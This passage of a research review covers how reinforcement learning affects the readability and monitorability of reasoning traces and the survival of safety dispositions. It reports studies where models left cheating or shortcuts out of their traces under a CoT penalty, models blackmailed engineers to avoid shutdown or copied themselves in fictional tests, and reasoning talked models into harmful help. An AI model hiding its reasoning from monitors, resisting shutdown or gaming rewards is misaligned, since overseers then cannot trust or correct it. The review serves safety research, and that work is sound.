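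This evidence is thin, though. It covers three models and one data set, and Qwen differs from the other two in more than its potential for sharpening. It also compares RLVR with SFT rather than a model before and after RLVR. SFT taught the models to copy short, clear solutions written by people, which could have made their traces easier to follow than the base model's. Some of the gap may therefore come from SFT improving readability rather than RLVR reducing it.

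In the published examples, the drift produced awkward English in which some words no longer referred to the right things. In one problem, Lily has 50 friends and Amy has 20 more. After RLVR, Gemma correctly gave Amy 70, then wrote that "Lily's total friends is 50 + 50 = 100", added 20, and reached the correct total of 120. A Llama trace gave $100 as the cost of a dog rather than the cost of grooming it, but still got the right price after the discount. A reward for the answer cannot correct such errors. Sullivan and Koller say that this drift is far less severe than the illegible text in some frontier models.

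They then replaced the instruction-following readers with models trained in the same way from the same base. The five RLVR versions of Llama were worse at following one another's traces than the five SFT versions were, and Gemma showed the same pattern. Each RLVR run seems to have changed the traces in its own way, as would be expected if the reward neither favoured nor penalized those changes. The SFT runs all copied the same demonstrations, which would keep them alike. With Qwen the result was reversed, and the RLVR versions were better at following one another's traces.

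No model in this experiment imitated traces before RLVR. The theory implies that imitation does not guarantee that the language will stay readable, but it is still unknown how much of an imitated style would survive on a new kind of task.

### Illegible text that the model uses

Odd text might be useless, like the vestigial steps described earlier, or it might influence the answer in ways readers can't follow. Sullivan and Koller tested whether the text mattered by giving their trained models a trace from a different problem. The probability that the RLVR versions of Llama assigned to their original answer fell by about 0.6 on average, so their answers depended on what the trace contained.

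They also cite Jose (2025), who found that frontier reasoning models sometimes put illegible passages inside otherwise valid traces. Removing those passages lowered performance considerably, which suggests that the models were using them. However, the gaps left by the removal may have caused some of the drop, as may also happen when words like "wait" and "but" are blocked.

A model may not need RL to use text that people can't read. Sullivan and Koller describe work by Zhu and colleagues (2026), who used prompting alone to compress text into a form that only language models could read. The models already had this ability after ordinary training, so an outcome reward could favour its use if it improved answers or helped them fit within a length limit.

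### Readable traces that may not inform

A reader may learn little from a trace about how the model reached its answer, even if the trace is in perfect English. Researchers call a trace monitorable if a reader can learn from it what the model is doing and why. Outcome reward doesn't measure this property, and two groups that studied how it changes during RLVR got results that seem to conflict.

In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO for 800 steps on different mixtures of tasks, rewarding only accuracy and format. Both models had learned to produce long traces before this training, so the experiment provides direct evidence of how outcome reward affects imitated reasoning.

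They measured informativeness mostly by adding a hint to a question and having another model judge from the trace whether the hint had influenced the answer. The score is the share of influenced cases that this model identified, multiplied by the share of other cases that it correctly cleared. A model that identifies 70% of the influenced cases and clears 80% of the others scores 0.56. Flagging every trace scores 0, and tossing a coin scores 0.25 on average.

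| Training tasks | Gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Traces thus became more informative early in RL without any reward for it, which is the "free gift" in the title. The table probably overstates how early the gains came. Its figure for the first 300 steps is the highest score in that period minus the starting score, so random variation alone would tend to make it positive. The later figure counts only gains above that peak.

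How informative the traces became also depended on the training tasks. When Qwen3-4B trained on science alone, its traces became slightly less informative on science questions and much less so on code. Instruction-following tasks helped most consistently, even when they came last. Adding 600 steps of them after general training gave peak scores of 0.64 for Qwen3-4B and 0.57 for the distilled model, compared with 0.54 and 0.42 without them. However, the models given the extra steps also trained for longer. Very hard training problems produced almost no gain. Better task performance didn't reliably come with more informative traces, and in some domains it came with less informative ones.

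Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, looked at two other properties. Causal importance measures how much the answer depends on the trace. They cut the trace off after each token $k$, make the model answer at once, and record the probability $p_k$ that it gives to its original answer. They then compare that with the probability $p_T$ after the full trace of $T$ tokens:

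$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}\big(p_k \,\|\, p_T\big)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence, between two coins that come up heads with probabilities $p_k$ and $p_T$. If a model gives "15" a probability of 0.9 before writing anything and the probability stays there, the score is 0. If the probability stays at 0.1 until the last line and then jumps to 0.9, the score is about 0.37 with natural logarithms.

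Their other measure, sufficiency, tests whether the trace leads to a definite answer without the question. The researchers remove the answer from the trace and have GPT-4o-mini guess it twice, once with the question and once without. The trace is sufficient if the two guesses agree. They point out that this test is lenient, because a trace can pass it with steps missing.

When an instruction-following Qwen2.5-3B model was trained with RLVR on each of 40 tasks, causal importance fell on 19 of them and sufficiency on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, so the model's answer was more or less fixed before it began to write. In geometry, traces after RLVR contained line equations and intersections that a reader could check. In a task about transforming matrices, the traces shrank to a general plan without the intermediate matrices, even though accuracy improved.

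On roughly half the tasks, RLVR did not degrade the traces. They seem to degrade when the model doesn't need to write anything down. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues trained further models to answer without writing a trace first. On the tasks where both scores had ended low, these models were about as accurate as the ones that reasoned first, and slightly better on average. On tasks where either score had ended high, reasoning first raised accuracy by about 18 points. This is what the earlier account of selection would predict for written reasoning that doesn't affect success.

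The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest because they test different things. A trace can mention a hint without determining the answer. Xiong and colleagues attribute their gains mainly to a narrower range of responses and more attention to the prompt, not to answers depending more on the trace. Unlike the Qwen2.5 models, their models had also imitated long reasoning traces first.

### What a few demonstrations change

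Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues tested the effect of imitation directly. They chose eight tasks, mostly puzzles or operations on grids and bits, on which both scores had ended near zero. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote traces that explained the steps as if to a student. They fine-tuned the model they were studying on some of these traces, without their final answers, and then ran RLVR as before. The scores are approximate.

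| Demonstration traces | Causal importance after RLVR | Sufficiency after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

With the same outcome reward and tasks, both properties kept rising during RLVR if the model had first seen demonstrations, but collapsed if it hadn't. Accuracy ended at about 30% without demonstrations and between 50% and 63% with the larger demonstration sets.

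The likely reason, as with priming for Countdown, is that the demonstrations made step-by-step reasoning common enough for RLVR to reinforce. But the traces also taught the model how to do the tasks, and in the 40-task experiment both scores rose reliably wherever accuracy had improved by more than 50 points. It is therefore hard to separate the effect of a clear style from that of a method that works.

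Even without demonstrations, how clear a model's traces were after RLVR depended partly on how clear they were before it. Across the 40 tasks, the rank correlation between a task's score before and after RLVR was 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency.

Adding either score to the reward also raised both, with little change in accuracy. Sufficiency still improved when the researchers removed paraphrases of the question before testing. They needed this check because a model could make its trace sufficient by definition by copying the question into it. This training is no longer outcome-only RL, because the reward depends on the trace.

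### Can a model change its traces on request?

If a model could write its reasoning in any style, the style of a trace would reflect the prompt more and the model's training less. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models had very little control over how they wrote their reasoning. The researchers gave 13 reasoning models problems along with an instruction about the trace, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid a certain word. The frontier models complied in between 0.1% and 15.4% of cases. They often noted in the trace that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. The research paper, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, adds that models follow instructions less well in their traces than in their final responses.

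Control was somewhat greater in larger models, but it fell when models reasoned for longer and during RL. In one 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on mathematics, the compliance rate fell more than tenfold during training.

By November, it was less clear whether reasoning would stay readable and informative. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that RL and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its traces, and that better pretraining and some architecture changes can let a model do more reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI calls measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies for how informative traces are, but concludes from them that traces will become harder to learn from as models grow more intelligent.

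The findings from March and November are compatible if the effect depends on what RL trains. The OLMo model was trained with RL only on mathematics, where requests about style would have been rare. Following such requests in the trace therefore earned no reward, and the tendency to do so could fade. RL on tasks with many detailed instructions might strengthen that tendency in the response, and it could then carry over to the trace. This is a guess, and it would be an uncomfortable result, because instruction-following tasks also made traces most informative in the experiments by Xiong and colleagues.

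Models from different developers also differ in how much control they have over their reasoning traces. Cheng (2026) notes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control than any other current model, and that even weaker Gemini models have more than OpenAI's. The post *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's own assessment that the traces of its Astra model contain less evidence of misbehaviour than those of earlier models. That decline could come from RL, a stronger pretrained model or something else, so it can't be attributed to outcome reward.

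### When the reward reaches the reasoning text

When only the outcome is rewarded, a model gains nothing on average by leaving something out of its reasoning trace, unless writing it down affects the answer. If the reward also depends on the trace's wording, the model can gain by omitting things. Google has published an example from a small training run that was not part of any released model. A penalty for taking shortcuts, or earning the reward without properly doing the task, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

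Cheng quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The penalty had therefore changed what the model wrote about its shortcuts without reducing its use of them. In a comparable run where the reward did not depend on the reasoning text, mentions of shortcuts stayed about level. This makes it fairly likely that the penalty, rather than RL alone, caused the model to stop mentioning them. It also shows that an imitated or inherited habit, here openness about shortcuts, can survive a period of RL that neither rewards nor penalizes it. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*,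 give the incident as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

Accidentally grading a model's reasoning during RL doesn't always have a visible effect. OpenAI found that it had done this with several models, including GPT-5.4 mini, and its analyses showed no clear loss of information in their reasoning traces. It couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it still expects that enough pressure of this kind would make traces less informative. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* broadly agrees that the findings are reassuring. Its author writes that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern that the incident would otherwise have caused. The two companies' incidents probably had different outcomes because the amount of pressure differed, though they may have differed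 in other ways too.

### Putting information back

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that developers should train directly for informative traces, in a separate stage after the usual training. Their reward measures how much a reader can learn from a trace about the output that follows it, beyond what the reader could learn from the prompt alone (the conditional mutual information). It doesn't grade the wording or look for particular content.

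The model writes $n$ traces $z_1, \dots, z_n$ for a prompt $x$, each followed by an output $o_i$. The reward for trace $i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\,\log\frac{\pi(o_i \mid x, z_i)}{\bar{p}_i}, \qquad \bar{p}_i = \frac{\pi(o_i \mid x, z_1) + \dots + \pi(o_i \mid x, z_n)}{n}$$

where $|o_i|$ is the length of the output in tokens. The formula compares the output's probability after its own trace with $\bar{p}_i$, its average probability after all the traces for that prompt. Suppose the output is a single token. If it has a probability of 0.9 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of three others, the average is 0.3 and the reward is $\log 3$, about 1.1. If the probability is 0.9 after all four, the reward is 0, because the output was predictable whichever trace the model wrote.

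The second case shows that the reward cannot distinguish a careful explanation from an empty trace when every response to a question ends in the same short answer, because all the rewards are then 0. Longer outputs, such as programs or written explanations, vary more and leave more for the trace to predict. An earlier paper, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), raises the separate concern that the trace might simply repeat the output if training pushed the same quantity to its limit.

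The method caps the reward for traces that are already informative, so that training focuses mostly on the vaguest ones. It also penalizes the model for changing which outputs follow a given trace. Without that penalty, a model could raise its score by giving its words new, private meanings, a concern close to Sullivan and Koller's.

Anwar and colleagues first tried this on traces damaged by a length penalty. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to write shorter traces, and a judge model rated from 0 to 4 how completely and clearly the traces explained the output. They then applied their own training on questions from GPQA, a set of hard science problems.

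| Test questions | Rating before shortening | Rating after shortening | Share of the loss recovered (%) | Share of the token savings kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 3.79 | 3.48 | 56 | 80 |
| MMLU-Pro, general knowledge | 3.96 | 3.87 | 42 | 82 |
| AIME, contest mathematics | 3.87 | 3.63 | 24 | 73 |

Shortening had removed some information along with the padding, and the model could recover part of it without going back to its original length. The amounts are small, though. On GPQA, the model recovered 56% of the loss, which is about 0.18 points on a four-point scale.

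The results were more striking for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model whose earlier training had taught it to leave cheating on programming tasks out of its traces. A monitoring model that read only the traces identified 1.4% of the cheating cases before the new training and 37.4% afterwards, so it still missed more than six in ten. Its false alarm rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Rewarding longer traces until they reached about the same length raised detection to only 3.9%. Without the penalty on changed meanings, the new training raised detection to 54.5%, but the monitoring model then also flagged a fifth of the honest solutions.

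Bakker and Anwar (2026) report in their own summary that models with undamaged traces also improved, and that these models' answers came to depend more on their reasoning. However, a score can rise either because the model describes more openly what it was already doing or because it switches to a way of solving the task that is easier to describe. The reward doesn't distinguish between the two, so a more informative trace after this training may describe new behaviour rather than the behaviour the old trace left out.

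## Safety dispositions when the later reward does not oppose them

A reader can judge the style of a reasoning trace from the trace alone, but must see how a model behaves across different situations to judge its dispositions. For example, a model might refuse every request for a poison recipe and still blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario where the model is about to be shut down.

Later RL can reward a safety disposition directly, for example by scoring how a model responds to harmful requests. More often, the reward has nothing to do with it. In RL on maths and code, harmful requests don't come up, so no sampled response contains a refusal to strengthen or weaken. Unlike the wording of a maths trace, refusals can therefore change only as a side effect, through parameters that they share with solving equations. (RL that pays a model for breaking rules is a separate problem, which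 comes later.)

### Knowing a rule and following it

Developers often teach a model dispositions by midtraining it on documents that describe how an AI should behave. A model trained this way can usually recite the rules. *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it also follows them.

The researchers invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns trading runs to crews. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter, which favours qualified crews that have had few runs that year and never mentions cost. Another set described dispatchers who pick the cheapest crews. The researchers trained separate copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of one set or the other. They then fine-tuned both on 8,192 example assignments in which the charter and the lowest price pointed to the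 same crew, so the examples taught the task without showing which motive was right.

On new cases where the two motives called for different choices, the model trained on text about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the profit-seeking model chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples, or 2%, changed to favour the opposite motive. This time the first model followed the charter in 13% of cases, and the profit-seeking model chose the cheapest crew in 46%.

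In conversation, the charter model that now mostly ignored the charter was hard to tell from the one that followed it, and the difference showed only when they assigned crews. Both could recall the clauses, and both stated a preference for following rules over making a profit about equally often. Without the conflicting examples, the model kept choosing the charter's crew as that crew became more expensive, but with them it chose that crew sharply less often as the price rose.

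The 164 examples that made up 2% of the fine-tuning data were its only direct evidence about which motive to follow, because both motives gave the same answer in the other 98%. This makes their effect less surprising. But real training data may well contain a few such examples by accident, and a developer who tested the model by asking about its values wouldn't notice their effect.

Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning by SFT on science, code and safety data, then applied RL on maths alone to make Phi-4-reasoning-plus. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) gives accuracy at identifying toxic statements as 86.7% before RL and 77.3% after, while accuracy on neutral statements rose from 84.7% to 90.5%. The model seems mainly to have become less likely to call a statement toxic. This test measures how the model classifies other people's words, and may be weak evidence of whether it would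 write something toxic on request.

### Refusals before and after maths-only RL

In this research, "refusal" can mean declining to answer when unsure or declining to help with something harmful. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that refusal rates often collapse after RLVR, but it is referring to the first kind, which RL nearly removed in the experiments with unanswerable maths problems. The evidence on refusing harmful requests is more reassuring.

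Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, gave Qwen models five sets of harmful prompts before and after further training, and had a classifier judge whether each answer was harmful. Pooled over all comparisons, the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points after RLVR on maths or code and rose by about 25 points after SFT on reasoning traces.

The pooled figure hides a difference between models. These are the results on the largest set, with 1,000 prompts:

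| Starting model | Later training | Harmful answers before (%) | Harmful answers after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR on maths (GRPO) | 62.6 | 52.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR on maths (REINFORCE++) | 62.6 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR on maths | 26.1 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on code | 14.3 | 14.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on maths | 14.3 | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR on maths | 9.9 | 15.7 |
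| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT on traces (OpenThinker) | 9.9 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT on traces (s1.1) | 9.9 | 50.3 |

On this set, both improvements after RLVR came from a model that initially answered most of the harmful requests. The instruction-tuned models are a better test of whether a disposition survives, because they initially refused most requests. All of them became slightly more harmful, and the largest model's rise from 9.9% to 15.7% is too big to be sampling error. However, that model hardly changed on the four smaller sets. For example, its harmful answers fell from 16% to 14% on prompts about physical safety and rose from 10% to 12% on another set of harmful questions. Maths-only RL therefore seems to leave most refusals in place, though it may weaken them somewhat, and it does far less damage than imitating maths traces.

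Cho and colleagues also offer a theory of why refusals survive. They group responses into kinds, and give each kind a probability $g$ of being correct and a probability $s$ of being safe. As in the earlier calculation, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the frequency of each kind by a factor, here $w = e^{g/\beta}$, and then rescales. The resulting change in the average safety rate satisfies

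$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[s]\big| \;\le\; \frac{\big|\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s, w)\big|}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w]}$$

If safety and correctness are independent, their covariance is zero and the safety rate stays the same, by the same argument as for other neutral traits.

When safety and correctness are related, a second limit on the change in the safety rate applies, and it depends only on how far the policy moves. This limit can be too loose to help. If the starting model solves a question half the time and the trained model always solves it, the limit is 1, which allows any change in the safety rate, even from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

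The theory also treats each prompt separately, as if training on equations could not affect responses to a request for a poison recipe. The small increases in the table must have come through shared parameters, which the theory leaves out. A KL penalty wouldn't necessarily prevent these increases, because RL software normally computes the penalty on the training prompts, which are all maths problems here.

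### Why imitated traces do more damage

*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) examined the internals of s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the model with the worst result in the table. While reasoning about a harmful request, the model often recognized that the request was harmful and then wrote a one-sentence justification that led it to help. These sentences were labeled by hand, 102 in all. At these points, the model's internal signal for perceived harm weakened and its signal for compliance grew stronger. The training data was about mathematics, so the model had no examples of this to imitate.

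Writing a reasoning trace can make a model less safe even when its parameters stay the same. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) tested Qwen3-8B on adversarial questions about deception. Its safety score was 0.90 without long reasoning and 0.71 with it. On the same questions, DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.35 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.91. These last two models share an architecture but were trained differently, so imitated traces may explain only part of the gap between them.

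RL avoids much of the damage because it trains on the model's own text. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters on one task at a time, such as Countdown or following instructions, and measured how far their average score fell on other tasks, including two sets of safety tests. SFT lowered the average considerably, even when the demonstrations were the starting model's own correct answers, while RL caused no noticeable drop. The safety scores appear only within that average, so the experiment supports the general pattern more than any claim about refusals.

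Forgetting depended mainly on whether the demonstrations were updated as the model changed. SFT forgot much less when the current model generated fresh demonstrations at the start of each pass through the data. Removing the KL penalty changed little, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the effect with a policy that has two peaks, one for what the model already knows and one for the new task. SFT on the new task moves probability away from the old peak to cover the target, while RL mostly shifts the new peak and leaves the old one in place. When the policy has only one peak, RL forgets slightly more than SFT. Refusals should therefore survive best in a model that already treats harmful requests and maths problems as different kinds of situation.

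### How firmly the disposition was taught

Midtraining on safety can make a model's final safety score depend less on whether later reinforcement learning includes safety prompts. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) applied GRPO to Qwen3-4B, using either a mixture of safety and general prompts or 5,000 general prompts with no safety reward. Without the safety prompts, the final safety score was 13.2 points lower for the base model, but only 1.4 points lower for a version first midtrained on safety. Both figures compare finished models, so part of the 13.2 points may be safety that the base model never learned rather than safety it lost.

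Agents, which act through tools instead of only answering, may also keep what they learn from safety training. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) measures persistence on a scale where 0 means that later helpfulness training erased the gain from safety training, and 1 means that it left the gain unchanged. Most of the gain persisted in every model tested. Models that had safety training last ended up much like models trained only on safety.

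Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal update from June 2026, offers a similar hint from a commercial model. The researchers fine-tuned a version of Gemini that had only been pretrained, using Gemini's SFT data, and concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and SFT together rather than from RL or other stages. They hadn't expected this, and they warn that it may not hold for other companies' models or later versions of Gemini.

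### Demonstrations with and without reasons

If a model acquires most of a disposition before RL, how developers teach it matters a good deal. Anthropic studied this after finding that its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the blackmail mostly to a gap in the safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, whereas in the scenarios the model acted through tools.

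They measured misconduct with "honeypots", scenarios that give the model a goal and an unethical way to reach it (blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime). Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 demonstrations of an assistant behaving well in similar scenarios lowered the misconduct rate only from 22% to 15%.

The researchers next added instructions while generating the demonstrations, such as to act openly, respect rules and leave important decisions to people. They removed the instructions before training. The assistant behaved well in both sets of demonstrations, but in the new set it was more likely to discuss its ethical reasons. The misconduct rate fell to about 3%.

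| Training data | Misconduct rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | 15 |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | about 3 |
| The same, with nearly three times as much data | about 1 |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | about 1 |
| The same, without the final rewriting of the advice | 19 |

In the advice data, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant talks it through, so the assistant does not face the dilemma itself. Training on this data worked as well as training on the largest set of honeypot demonstrations, and used about a twenty-eighth as much text. The resulting model also did better on a broader audit of misbehaviour, which suggests that it had learned more than how to pass the honeypots. Most of the benefit depended on a last step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act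 and why.

The "reasoning" in these demonstrations is the explanation the assistant gives the user. The researchers had switched off Claude's separate reasoning traces for these data sets, so the result applies only to imitated explanations.

How much the content of the reasons matters is also uncertain. de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested the idea on a much simpler habit, putting the final answer in a box. They trained Qwen3-4B on boxed answers to maths questions and tested it on other kinds of prompt, such as requests for gift ideas. It boxed 10.3% of those answers. When each demonstration began with the sentence "I always put my final answer in" a box, the figure rose to 94.5%. But an irrelevant sentence saying that the question was one of a larger set also raised it, to 62.5%, and the researchers can't explain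 why. Some of the benefit of giving reasons may therefore not depend on their content.

### Harmlessness RL after good preparation

Kutasov and colleagues also tried midtraining on documents about the constitution combined with fictional stories of AIs behaving well, which reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations.

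To test whether such gains survive RL, the researchers prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model. One received only general fine-tuning, mostly on harmless tasks such as maths and coding. The other three were first trained on the constitution documents. One of these then received the same general fine-tuning, another was trained on high-quality demonstrations of harmless behaviour, and the third was trained to answer questions about its values. All four then went through the same RL.

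The models that started with the documents and demonstrations were still better aligned after RL. Alignment continued to improve during RL, even in the version that had only general fine-tuning.

The researchers ran this RL in environments that target harmlessness, because those environments seemed most likely to reduce misconduct. The reward therefore reinforced much the same behaviour that the models had already learned. The experiment shows that good preparation adds to the safety training that follows it, but it doesn't test whether the disposition would survive a long run of RL on maths and code with no safety reward.

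RL also improved the models' factual recall of the constitution but not their answers to open-ended questions about their values. Before RL, models that recalled more of the constitution gave better open-ended answers, and models that gave better open-ended answers did better on the blackmail test. After RL, recall was therefore no longer a good sign of the disposition.

### Midtraining followed by reasoning RL

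OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a harder test, using a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The midtraining documents came from Tice and colleagues (2026) and described AIs choosing either a good or a bad action in invented scenarios. One copy of the model was midtrained on 230,000 documents about good choices, another on the same number about bad choices, and a third skipped midtraining. All three were then trained with SFT and RLVR on maths, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

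What was left afterwards depended on how closely a test resembled the documents:

- On multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios, the model that had read about good choices scored highest and the one that had read about bad choices scored lowest. The differences were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found.
- On most tests of conversation, the two models that had read documents scored about the same, and at least as well as the one that had not. The good documents led to better behaviour in a blackmail scenario, but the bad ones led to better behaviour on a benchmark of difficult trade-offs.
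- On tests of agents, the three models were about equal on average. Some of these tests came from Schoen and colleagues (2025) and look for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or underperforming on purpose. Others set impossible coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating.

OpenAI called the results negative, concluding that the effects of midtraining tend to disappear after reasoning training. The team that wrote the documents was more hopeful about the same data, because the effect persisted through heavy RL on tests close to the documents, and results also improved on some of the scheming tests. The team had made the documents in only about three days for a narrow experiment, so better ones might have a larger effect.

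Both sides accept that, in most settings, training on documents about bad choices helped about as much as training on documents about good ones. Both suggest this is because the documents made questions of alignment more prominent to the model without giving it a particular character. If so, the effect that persisted was closer to a learned sensitivity to the topic than to a disposition.

The disagreement is mainly about which tests should count. A disposition should carry over to unfamiliar situations, so the agent tests deserve more weight. The documents made little difference on those tests, which may reflect a failure to generalize more than a loss during RL. On most of the conversation tests, all three models became better aligned as RL went on, so RL was not destroying good behaviour in general.

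Anthropic's more encouraging results are compatible with this. Its documents described one character in depth and its RL rewarded harmlessness, while OpenAI's documents described many unrelated AIs and its RL used maths and code. Either difference could explain why the results differ, and no experiment has yet varied them separately.

### RL that leaves the motive open

Baines and colleagues come closest to showing how RL can weaken a taught motive without opposing it. They repeated their dispatch experiment with Gemma-4-26B-A4B, again using only assignments where the charter and the lowest price agreed, so the model could earn the full reward by acting on either motive.

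After SFT on those assignments, the model that had read about the charter followed it 34% more often than a control model that had read unrelated text. When the researchers used GRPO instead, without reasoning traces, the gain was only 8%. All the models they trained this way ended up choosing the cheapest crew slightly more than half the time.

One possible reason is that prices are easier to use than the charter. To apply the charter, a model has to check each crew's skill, specialty and workload, then compare the qualified crews by their history. If it makes more mistakes doing this than comparing prices, responses that rely on price will succeed more often early in training, and RL will favour them. In the earlier formula, $a-b$ would then be negative for the charter even though the reward is neutral between the two motives. SFT differs because it supplies the right choice every time,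 however the model would have reached it. This explanation is a guess that the experiment didn't test.

Letting the model reason helped it keep the motive. The charter documents gave a moderate advantage before RL, and 256 steps of RL reduced that advantage only slightly. But the model's reasoning traces didn't reliably predict its choices. It often used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting phrases it could only have learned in midtraining, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Baines and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

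A taught motive can also fail to generalize to rules that later training leaves out. When the fine-tuning examples covered five of the charter's seven clauses, every model learned those five. GLM-4.5-Air complied with the other two 53% of the time if it had been trained on the charter documents and 19% if it hadn't. The figures for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model were 37% and 26%. The gains were smaller when the documents described those two clauses but contained no examples of anyone following them.

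In a second setting, the models read about an invented programming language, "Python 4", which ends every line with two semicolons and has a third truth value, "Perhaps". Fine-tuning on half of the special rules made the models follow the other half less. The fine-tuning never contradicted the other half, but it seems to have taught the models that those rules didn't apply.

Most of these results come from a single training run per condition, and the authors expect that AI companies have better methods than the public ones they used. They found that midtraining works well when later training demonstrates everything midtraining is meant to teach. That fits Anthropic's results, but developers want midtraining precisely for the situations they can't demonstrate.

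### Replay and wash-out tests

A developer can check how firmly a model holds a disposition with a wash-out test, which means training the model further on harmless, unrelated text and watching whether the behaviour fades. De la Fuente and Conmy ran this test on two public versions of Qwen3-32B. Li, Wichers and colleagues had used Claude's responses to train both versions to see things in terms of impermanence, so that they would be less attached to their own survival. The test measured how often the models chose to kill someone or copy themselves elsewhere in fictional scenarios.

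One version had learned the outlook from SFT alone, and the other was midtrained on documents about it before SFT. Both were then trained on ordinary questions with answers from Qwen3-32B itself. At the worst point, the SFT-only version had lost 88% of its improvement over the original model, while the midtrained version had lost 39%. The same training raised both models' scores on GPQA science questions, so a developer who tracked only capabilities would have missed the loss.

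Replay offers some protection. While teaching the new behaviour, the developer mixes in ordinary questions along with the model's own answers. In another experiment with Qwen3-32B, this kept the safer behaviour and prevented most of the fall in science scores that Claude's text would otherwise have caused. Adding the same answers after teaching the behaviour restored the scores but eroded the behaviour, much as in the wash-out test. Answers from another Claude model did not restore the scores.

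These experiments used only SFT, and the wash-out comparison had one run of each version. RL changes a model's other behaviors less than SFT does, so it might wash out a disposition more slowly. De la Fuente and Conmy call capability-focused RL an important next test.

### Rewarding good conduct during RL

A developer can include a safety disposition in the reward instead of hoping that it survives. Jia and colleagues compared SFT and RL as ways to make reasoning models safer. The benefit of SFT depended heavily on whether the demonstrations suited the model. One set of safety traces, distilled from R1, raised the average safety score of DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model by 0.39 but that of an IBM Granite model by only 0.02. RL, which rewarded safe responses without requiring the model to copy traces, gave steadier gains and preserved reasoning ability better.

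OpenAI tried this on a larger scale. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5% of the data in an ordinary RL run with conversations that tested 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, caution about risks and openness to correction. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response. The control model received the same amount of RL, using only the standard data.

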